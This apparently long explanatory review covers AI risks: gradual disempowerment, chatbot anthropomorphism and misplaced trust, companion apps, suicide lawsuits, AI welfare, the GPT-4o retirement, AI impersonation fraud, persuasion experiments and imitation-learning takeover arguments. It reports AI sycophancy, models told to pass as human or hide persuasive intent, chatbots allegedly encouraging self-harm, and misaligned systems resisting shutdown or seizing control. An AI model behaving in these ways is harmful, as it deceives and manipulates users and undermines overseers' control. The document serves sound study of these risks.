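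Competition could drive this process even if nobody wants the outcome. Suppose firms that let AI make decisions without human approval start with 5 per cent of a market and grow by 20 per cent a year, while more cautious firms grow by 5 per cent. The less cautious firms would have half the market after about 22 years, even if no cautious manager changed policy. Governments face similar pressure if a rival state's AI can plan or fight faster than their own officials.

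*Who's in Charge?* (2026) connects this to how individuals use chatbots. A team of people and AI might produce work that no longer reflects the people's own values, yet beat all-human teams because it is faster or more capable. A growing share of important work would then come from teams like that.

### Ownership, votes and AI advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people can lose their wages without losing their wealth. If AI systems own nothing, all the income they produce goes to the people who own them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. The essay argues that a few people would probably become very powerful, and that it is hard to see how political leaders and the heads of AI companies would lose power too.

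This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power. But it does little to reassure people who live on wages and own few shares, and the essay accepts that economic power would become much more concentrated. Ownership also depends on law, so owners who don't control the state rely on those who do to continue to respect their property.

Voting is a more widely shared protection. Citizens could use it to tax AI companies or to keep people in particular jobs, and they wouldn't lose those powers just because their labour had lost its value. But a vote matters less if officials can't check the advice they get from AI, or if the government can ignore the result with few consequences. This situation is often compared to that of states that live on oil revenue. Many of them neglect their citizens, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, does not.

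People might also have AI advisers that tell them the truth and act for them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that leaders with truthful advisers would see a disaster coming and have every reason to cooperate to prevent it. *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a reply from one of the original paper's authors, points out that companies and states would have AI advisers too, probably better ones. Someone suing a large company today faces human lawyers and may outwit them, but with AI on both sides, the company could pay for more computing power. Its systems could also share information and act together, while millions of personal advisers would work for people who want different things.

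That reply still favours giving people AI advisers, but concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to protecting its citizens' power. This seems right, although it means relying partly on the state, which, according to the theory, will stop listening to its citizens.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario leaves out conflict. The scenario includes feedback that makes each loss worse, but none that slows or reverses the process, such as people organising against it. People do resist technologies that threaten them, so a smooth loss of power is unlikely. But strikes and boycotts work best while employers still need workers and customers, so how early people resist matters a great deal.

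A slow process gives people more time to notice and respond than an AI takeover would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. The essay describes itself as very rough, and this figure is one person's judgment.

Even severe disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe only if people had no realistic way to regain their influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that increased automation alone isn't enough to show that they couldn't regain it. The fall in entry-level hiring is therefore evidence about, at most, the first steps of this theory.

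### Humanoid robots

Replacing people in physical work, such as lifting boxes or changing bedsheets, requires robots as well as software. Most workplaces have stairs, door handles, tools and shelves that suit human bodies. A robot with legs, arms and hands could in principle use all of them, so an employer wouldn't have to rebuild the workplace. Using such a robot would be a physical version of the easy swap that Brynjolfsson thinks managers favour.

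But a robot on two legs has to keep balancing, and it can hurt someone if it falls. If a 70-kilogram robot falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules, roughly the energy of a 5-kilogram weight dropped from 11 metres. That is about seven times the 79 joules of kinetic energy the same robot has when walking at 1.5 metres a second, although a slow robot could still crush someone against a wall.

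An emergency stop is less useful on a walking robot. Cutting the power to a factory robot arm usually makes it safer, but a walking robot may collapse onto the person it was about to hit. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, a safety standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. Employers can keep these robots behind barriers, but this gives up much of the advantage of a machine that can work among people. On a flat floor, a robot with a wide wheeled base may be cheaper and safer.

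### Copying the worker or only the work

A machine can replace people without resembling them. Brookings' *The Turing Transformation*, a policy-brief version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues, describes Almon Strowger, a 19th-century American undertaker who allegedly believed that a local telephone operator was sending his customers to her husband, a rival undertaker. Strowger devised a switch that had no hands or voice but connected calls automatically. The job of telephone operator, which once employed more than 200,000 Americans, has almost disappeared.

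A machine can still replace a person more easily if it resembles one. A humanoid robot fits a workplace designed for people, and a chatbot that understands ordinary instructions can take over an office task without much reorganisation. In some jobs, customers may also want something that feels like a person, as they do with companion chatbots.

Brynjolfsson's example of augmentation suggests that building machines unlike people wouldn't protect workers. He contrasts Amazon, which combined people and machines to sell books in a new way, with a bookshop that swaps its cashiers for robots. Amazon created new jobs and gave customers far more choice, but it also took business from ordinary bookshops. A cashier could lose her job to a robot or to a website that made her shop unprofitable, and either way she would need a new source of income.

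## What happens when people treat a machine as a person?

Some machines cause problems because people respond to them as if they were people, whereas a self-service till can take a cashier's job without any customer thinking of it as a person. Weizenbaum noticed this response with ELIZA, whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after typing a few lines to it, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private.

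Researchers call it the "ELIZA effect" when people credit a program with more understanding or empathy than its workings justify. People need very little prompting to see a mind. Freire and colleagues describe a classic experiment by the psychologists Heider and Simmel, in which people watched triangles and circles move and saw a story of pursuit, conflict and escape.

One explanation for why people treat machines as people is that false alarms did our ancestors little harm. Suppose ignoring a hidden predator is 1,000 times as harmful as running from a rustling bush. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,000, so a well-adapted animal will run from many empty bushes. This explanation is hard to test, and it doesn't account for why people see a chatbot as a friend rather than a threat. Fluent language is probably the more important cue.

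It is less clear that people believe a chatbot is a person. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries talked to a chatbot for about four minutes. When asked, 75 per cent rated it as conscious. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Participants talked more about how well the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

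In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) found that 529 people rated ChatGPT higher than infants and animals on ability to think but lower on ability to feel. News stories that described it in human terms didn't change these ratings. Most people seem to talk to a chatbot much as they would to a person, without being convinced that it feels anything.

### Five groups of risk

Freire and colleagues' five groups of concerns overlap, but each has its own focus:

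- Epistemic risks concern knowledge and trust. People may take a fluent, confident answer for an accurate one.
- Affective risks concern emotion. People may become dependent on a chatbot or neglect their own needs to look after it.
- Risks to human agency include losing skills through lack of practice. In one experiment, drivers who followed spoken and visual directions were worse at recognising their route afterwards than drivers who used paper maps.
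- Normative risks concern blame and rights. People may blame a machine for a decision its makers are responsible for, or grant it rights without good evidence that it can feel.
- Societal and institutional risks arise when organisations exploit these reactions. A friendly customer-service bot may encourage people to reveal things to a company that they think they are telling a confidant.

The evidence for several of these risks comes from philosophical argument or from surveys taken at one point in time. Researchers have tested the risk of misplaced trust most directly.

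### Accepting wrong answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. It uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own judgment. Using a calculator doesn't count, because the person still decides what to calculate and what to do with the result.

The participants worked on puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting one to others.

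In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. People with one got 71.0 per cent right when its advice was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. Although about half of the chatbot's advice was wrong, people who had it were more confident in their answers. Their confidence averaged 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for people without it.

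The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence, since many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure, but people consulted the chatbot on only 53 per cent of the puzzles where it would have been wrong. If it had no effect on the puzzles where people didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where they did (14.3/0.528).

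People with the chatbot still did better overall, because good advice helped more than bad advice hurt. A chatbot that is right with probability *a* raises the average score if

25.2*a* > 14.3(1 − *a*),

which means it has to be right only about 36 per cent of the time. This figure is so low because people did badly on these puzzles by themselves. A doctor who is usually right would need a much more accurate adviser, and one wrong answer could matter more than many right ones.

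The second experiment gave some participants a 30-second limit, which lowered scores but did not change the pattern. In the third, Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. The share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

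Feedback may matter more than money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science and logic questions with a chatbot. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right later persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without feedback, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48 per cent, so people had not learned which to trust. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sore knee or a difficult marriage may never find out that the advice was bad.

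Paying people to be accurate only partly offset the effect of bad AI advice in a study covered by The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*. The researchers chose a model that was usually wrong on their questions. Without AI, people admitted they didn't know 44 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was 27 per cent. With AI, they admitted it 3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy was 9 per cent. Payment raised these figures to 8 and 16 per cent.

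### Does a human manner cause the trust?

None of this shows that people trust chatbots because they seem human. Shaw and Nave, for example, varied the chatbot's accuracy but not how human it seemed.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 Americans to rate ChatGPT's mental abilities and to say which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. The participants then saw an answer labelled as ChatGPT's and could change their own. The labelled answers actually came from earlier human participants, which let the researchers control their accuracy.

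People who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent were much more likely to take its advice. Those who thought it had more feelings were slightly less likely to. There was also strong evidence that people who thought it was conscious did not follow its advice more, even though they said they trusted it more in general, so surveys that measure only stated trust may mislead. Someone who wants relationship advice might care more about whether ChatGPT has feelings than someone comparing the populations of Colombia and Germany.

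This is a correlation, so it can't show that believing in ChatGPT's intelligence made people take its advice. People who already rely on ChatGPT may rate it as more intelligent for that reason.

*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot instructed to be more or less warm and more or less competent. Going from the lowest to the highest competence raised people's trust by about 2.3 points on a seven-point scale. The same change in warmth raised trust by only 0.6 points but made the chatbot seem much more human. Competence had no clear effect on how human it seemed.

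Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' second study involved 2,400 people in six countries. Some talked to a chatbot with a human name, varied reply times, informal language and a warm manner, while others talked to a plain, factual one. In a game with money at stake, people entrusted almost exactly the same number of points to each. The conversations were about everyday topics such as food, so the result may not apply to medical or financial advice. Trust may also differ between countries. Brazilians reported more trust in a more human-like chatbot, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one version, but the researchers warn against firm conclusions about single countries.

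Jones and colleagues also compared chatbots with real human advisers. People followed the chatbots 83 per cent of the time and the humans 65 per cent, which suggests that resembling a person is not the main reason people trust chatbots. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Shaw suggests that human experts sometimes show doubt or admit that a subject is outside their area, and that AI rarely does. On that view, people might trust chatbots less if they were more like human experts in this respect.

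But conversation itself seems to matter. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, chatbots that discussed a question were far more persuasive than a message that just gave an answer. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. Removing a chatbot's ability to converse might therefore reduce misplaced trust a good deal, while removing its name and warmth would probably leave most of that trust in place.

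### Friends who are always available

Human-like design had a clearer effect on how much people used a chatbot. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, people sent more messages to the most human-like version than to the plainest one. The difference was small, and may have arisen partly because the human-like version also wrote more. Kadambi and colleagues found that warmth also made people feel closer to a chatbot.

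When people treat a chatbot as a person, the companies that sell companion chatbots benefit, and so do some lonely people. De Freitas and colleagues found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025) that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. Their longest study lasted a week, so it can't show what happens to someone who relies on a companion for years.

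*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject.

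Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were linked to slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but also to less emotional dependence. The lower dependence doesn't fit the idea that more intimate conversations make people more dependent.

Most worryingly, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than not using one.

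A study by Zhang and colleagues also leaves cause and effect unclear. They surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, and some participants also donated their chat histories. Freire and colleagues report that people with fewer friends and relatives to rely on were more likely to use the service mainly for companionship. Those who did had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively or revealed a lot about themselves. Companions may have harmed some of these people, but people who are already unhappy also have more reason to look for one.

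There is better evidence that companies can exploit attachment. Some companion apps respond to a user's goodbye with a message designed to keep the person talking, and De Freitas and colleagues tested such messages in experiments. One app, Flourish, didn't use them, so companies can choose to build companion chatbots without them.

People who become attached to a chatbot can also start looking after it. Laestadius and colleagues studied 582 posts about mental health from an online forum for users of Replika, a companion app. Some users believed that their chatbot had needs and put those needs before their own. The posts came from people who chose to write about their mental health, so they can't be used to estimate how common this is.

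### Delusion and self-harm

A person in crisis may tell a chatbot things that they tell nobody else. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this comes to

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week.

OpenAI gave the same percentage for signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count.

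A service with so many users will attract many people who are already suicidal, so these figures don't mean that ChatGPT caused 1.2 million crises. Some of these people may get help from it. But small differences in how it responds affect many people. If its answers made matters worse for one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, that would be 1,200 people a week. If they persuaded one in 100 to call a friend or a doctor, 12,000 people would benefit.

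Chatbots could reinforce a delusion by agreeing with it. Researchers call a chatbot's tendency to flatter people or tell them what they want to hear "sycophancy". Training on human ratings may strengthen this tendency, because people often prefer answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model too flattering. A chatbot can also keep responding all night to someone who believes they are on a secret mission, while a friend may grow worried or bored after a few hours.

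The press has called such cases "AI psychosis". Freire and colleagues object that this label sounds like a diagnosis without being one, and blurs important clinical differences. It is also hard to tell whether a chatbot started a delusion or became part of one that had already begun.

One of the two lawsuits that have drawn the most attention to chatbots and suicide concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship and had encouraged him to die. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, but a judge at that stage has to assume that the allegations are true. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to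 settle with her and several other families, which does not establish that the chatbot caused his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility. It argued that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

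There is little dispute that the conversations took place, but their effect on the two boys is contested. On the day the Raine lawsuit was filed, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This matters because people who treat a chatbot as a confidant are likely to have the longest conversations.

A human-like manner probably matters more here than for ordinary advice. A search engine can also return dangerous information, but it doesn't express love or ask someone to keep a secret. Freire and colleagues suggest that encouragement from a trusted confidant may have a stronger emotional effect than the same words from an impersonal tool. This is plausible, though nobody could ethically test it on people at risk of suicide.

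### Could the machine deserve concern?

Some people worry about the chatbot's welfare as well as the user's. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake. On most views, a dog has moral status because it can suffer, while a toaster has none.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, warned in August 2025 about "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show all the outward signs of consciousness whether or not they are conscious. He saw no evidence that existing systems were conscious, but thought developers could build convincing imitations within a few years. He expected that many users would then believe the systems were conscious and campaign for AI rights, or even citizenship. He wants companies to build AI that helps people without appearing to be a person.

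In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that there was a realistic chance that some AI systems would soon be conscious, and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of consciousness. They didn't claim that any existing system was conscious. If a system can suffer, refusing it any moral status could wrong it, and developers might run millions of copies of it.

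Wrongly treating a machine as a person can also do harm. People could spend money on machines that feel nothing, and grow attached to them, while neglecting people and animals that can feel. A company might blame its product for a harmful decision. If the law protected AI systems from shutdown, people could lose their simplest defence against a dangerous one.

Precautions are easier to judge one at a time. If there is a probability *p* that a system can suffer, and a precaution with drawbacks *c* would prevent harm *h* if it can, the precaution is worth taking when *ph* > *c*. Nobody knows *p*, but even a small value could justify a precaution with minor drawbacks. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, partly for the models' possible welfare, which inconveniences users very little. A legal right not to be switched off would have far greater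 drawbacks, so it would need much stronger evidence.

What a chatbot says about its feelings is poor evidence for *p*. A model that learned from human writing can describe pain or loneliness whether or not it feels anything, and developers can also train it to deny having feelings. Public sympathy is also a poor guide. Colombatto and colleagues found that the more people used companion apps, the more likely they thought ChatGPT was to be conscious, but found no such link for the use of ordinary chatbots. People may protect the most charming machines and overlook any system that can suffer but has no face or voice.

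Suleyman's advice is partly compatible with the case for AI welfare. A company can avoid making its chatbot seem lonely or afraid while researchers look for better evidence of consciousness than what it says. The two conflict if companies treat the lack of visible feeling as proof that there is nothing to investigate.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

A chatbot can be hard to withdraw once people are attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner, while others preferred the way the old model wrote. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

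On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which would be about 800,000 people if the total was 800 million. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

The protests helped delay GPT-4o's retirement by six months, even though OpenAI already knew that the model had a problem with flattery. It was also the model that Adam Raine had used. OpenAI was still able to withdraw it, and customers complain when companies discontinue ordinary software too.

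According to the misalignment argument, a system with an unintended goal may resist being switched off. In GPT-4o's case, the resistance came from its users. OpenAI was able to wait six months while most of them moved to newer models. But a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in a popular AI companion might have to withdraw it within hours, while many customers begged the company to keep it.

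## What happens when a machine passes for a human?

The people who protested when OpenAI retired GPT-4o knew that it was software. A machine that passes for a human can also harm people who would never befriend a chatbot, because they think they are dealing with a colleague, a customer or a fellow voter.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called machines that pass for human "counterfeit people". In *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that powerful companies and governments could use fake people to distract, confuse and frighten citizens into giving up control. He wanted to outlaw these machines, which he called "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*).

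Dennett compared fake people to fake money. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote from a stranger because forgeries are rare and forgers risk prison. People trust strangers for similar reasons, since someone who lies can lose a job, a friend or a lawsuit. A fake person risks none of these, and its victims may never find out who was running it.

### Harm to people who are never fooled

A fake person harms whoever believes in it, but fakes can also harm people who never meet one. Suppose that answering a genuine message from a stranger is worth £10 to the recipient on average, and answering a fake one costs £90. If a fraction *f* of the messages are fake, answering is worthwhile only when

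10(1 − *f*) > 90*f*,

which means that fewer than one message in ten is fake. If the share of fakes rises from 5 to 15 per cent, a sensible recipient stops answering strangers at all. The other 85 per cent of senders are honest, but they no longer get a reply. Good fakes also help liars, since someone caught on a genuine recording can claim that a machine made it.

In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), the philosopher Eric Schliesser called Dennett's essay alarmist. The example supports Dennett's basic point about trust, but not his prediction that fake people could destroy civilisation. The example involves strangers, and people have other ways to check on those they know. Most of the evidence comes from single conversations, which can't show whether trust is falling across society.

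### Playing Turing's game with GPT-4.5

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 284 people to play a version of Turing's game. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

When OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a particular persona, interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. They identified the real person in only 27 per cent of these games, far below the 70 per cent Turing predicted as an upper limit. When the model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human but wasn't given a persona, interrogators picked it only 36 per cent of the time.

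The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who liked video games and internet culture. The instructions told the model to use some slang, leave out full stops, keep most replies under five words and not pretend to know much about the world. The model was equally capable with and without this persona, so the difference came from its manner. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human-like a machine is, and that intelligence alone is no longer enough to pass.

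Turing expected a machine to do better at passing for human if it made deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and GPT-4.5 did better partly by seeming to know less. Interrogators were often right when they judged a player to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know. But they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games, while they made small talk in 61 per cent.

Seeming human still takes skill. GPT-4.5 had to stay in character whatever the interrogator typed, and to seem more human than a real person in the same game. But ELIZA also fooled interrogators 23 per cent of the time, in some cases because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Passing seems to require a good deal of ability, but it also seems to be a poor measure of how much ability a machine has.

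These games were played in English in the United States. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a similar test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish and let the model write its own instructions for playing a human. They expected it to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. The judges' final choice was correct in 17 of the 36 games and wrong in 16, and they were undecided in three.

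The model passed by the standard Segersven and Henttonen set in advance, since the judges did no better than chance. With only 36 games, however, the result is also compatible with judges being right about twice as often as they are wrong. The judges often took slang or a missing comma as a sign of a human. When they relied on language, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about personal experience or tested for known weaknesses of language models.

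### Impersonation for money

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a request for secret transactions that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video call with what appeared to be the finance chief and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which the Hong Kong police believe the fraudsters made from publicly available recordings. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

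AI mattered most in this case after the employee had become suspicious. A video call with several familiar people used to be a good way to settle such doubts.

Many impersonators don't need a fake face, though. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) describes an elderly buyer in Missouri who was about to complete a property purchase in March 2025. The buyer received an email that seemed to come from the title company, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. After the buyer complained, FBI staff had the account frozen before the money was gone. The FBI doesn't mention AI in this case.

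The same report was the FBI's first to count complaints involving AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists 22,364 such complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the nearly $21 billion lost to all internet crime in the report. Warnings about cloned voices usually focus on people over 60, and AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share of the AI-related losses at $352 million.

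iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* points out that these figures count complaints that referred to AI. The FBI thinks the true losses may be higher. A victim may never learn that a voice was fake, and many victims don't report the crime. Others may blame AI when a human impostor fooled them.

The total also covers much more than counterfeit people. Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of it. According to Techlicious, victims lost just over $5 million to calls from supposed relatives in distress, the scam most closely associated with cloned voices. Losses to people impersonating government officials nearly doubled, from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025, but the FBI figures don't show how much of that increase involved AI.

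### Persuasion by volume

A political campaign only has to keep voters talking and, unlike a fraudster, doesn't have to pass for a particular person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models instructed to change their minds. The participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

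Giving the models a participant's existing views, or training them with personal details such as age and party, added less than one point to their persuasive effect. Telling them to offer facts and evidence made them 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade, and extra training for persuasion added as much as 51 per cent.

One training method produced a second model that predicted how persuasive a reply would be and chose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. With its help, a small open-weight model became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, so a group wouldn't need a leading model to run an effective campaign.

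The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, but accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. When the instructions for one version of GPT-4o emphasised facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

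*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, professional fundraisers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and AI raised an extra 21.3 pence.

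The participants didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine, but AI probably didn't win by seeming like an unusually good human. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, participants rated it as more human-like but were less persuaded by it. It then only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them.

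The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims strongly predicted persuasion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. This is a correlation, and nobody knows whether each claim adds to the persuasive effect or whether a long list just makes a case look strong.

A secret campaign that wants its AI to pass for human may therefore have to make it less persuasive. But the AI could still match a well-coached debating champion in thousands of conversations at once.

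The effects also fade. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But an AI could talk to the same voter every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test the effects of repeated conversations.

### Does it help to know that it's an AI?

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying it as AI, which was not a meaningful difference. When participants also saw its instructions, including the order to hide that it was trying to persuade them, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

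Even in the group without a label, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the label gave most people no new information. The experiment therefore shows that people can be persuaded by something they know is a machine, but it can't show what happens when someone who thought they were talking to a human learns that it was a machine.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policy. Some were told that an AI had written them, some were told that a human expert had, and others saw no label. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how much people changed their minds. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite a similar result for conversations.

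Older results are more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. But someone can call an argument unpersuasive and still move towards its conclusion, so comparing people's opinions before and after gives better evidence.

An argument about housing policy can be equally good whoever makes it, which may be why labeling it as AI-generated has so little effect. In impersonation fraud, however, victims obey because of the false identity. An "AI-generated" label on the fake finance chief would probably have ended the scam at Arup. Participants in these experiments also agreed to have the conversation. Many people might ignore a political message if they knew a machine had sent it, so seeming human could matter more for starting a conversation than for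 winning the argument.

### Can people learn to tell the difference?

People adapted to junk email, and they may adapt to fake people too. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) cites evidence that judges with more experience, or more knowledge of language models, are better at spotting the models. In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators were most accurate when they said something bizarre or told the other player to ignore its previous instructions. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the facts and slang right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

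But experience isn't a reliable defence. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between judges' accuracy and how much they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots. Developers can also train away any weakness that becomes well known. The judges in these games knew that one of the players was a machine, whereas an employee on a video call has no particular reason to test a colleague. A forger with access to AI-detection software can likewise keep changing a fake until it passes.

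Some researchers propose proof of personhood instead. A trusted organisation would check once that someone is a real person and issue a digital credential, which the holder could show to websites without giving a name. If each person could have only one, it would be hard for anyone to pose as 10,000 voters. Hackenburg and colleagues expect identity checks on online platforms to limit how many people a persuasive AI can reach.

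But people could sell or rent out their credentials. If they rented for £5 each, credentials for 10,000 fake voters would cost £50,000, which is too much for most spammers but affordable for a national campaign. A verified person could also let an AI write every message. And a credential that hides its holder's name proves that a person exists without making that person accountable for lies, and accountability was central to Dennett's argument about trust. Making holders traceable would help, but would expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents.

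People who check a request through a separate channel don't have to recognise whether it came from a machine. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account that appeared in the Missouri case. The earlier freeze had put the receiving bank on alert, so it asked the sender's bank whether the payment instructions were real. The FBI reports that the sender's bank was able to recall the money. Companies can require a call to a known number before any large transfer, which would also stop human impostors. This works less well for a voter who hears from a stranger and has no trusted number to call.

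## Would a machine that imitates humans be less likely to seize control?

A fake colleague on a video call is dangerous because it acts like a person, but the same behavior might be a safeguard in a much more powerful machine, since few people try to take over the world and nobody has succeeded. Imitation learning trains a system to do what a human would do in the same situation. The pre-training of language models is the largest example.

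Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of any human, and training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from one. They conclude that anyone who predicts extinction from an advanced imitator needs an unusually careful argument.

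They answer six such arguments. Most of them describe how some part of the imitator could take over its behaviour. Four can be told briefly:

- The Cartesian demon argument (Paul Christiano, 2016) is that a predictor might explain its data as a broadcast by intelligent beings elsewhere, who will later slip in harmful "mistakes". Cohen and Hutter reply that leaving out the beings always gives a simpler explanation.
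- The simplicity of optimality argument (David Krueger, 2019) is that "do X as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "do X as a human would", so an imitator may learn the simpler rule. They reply that a system clever enough to take over the world could tell human planning from perfect planning.
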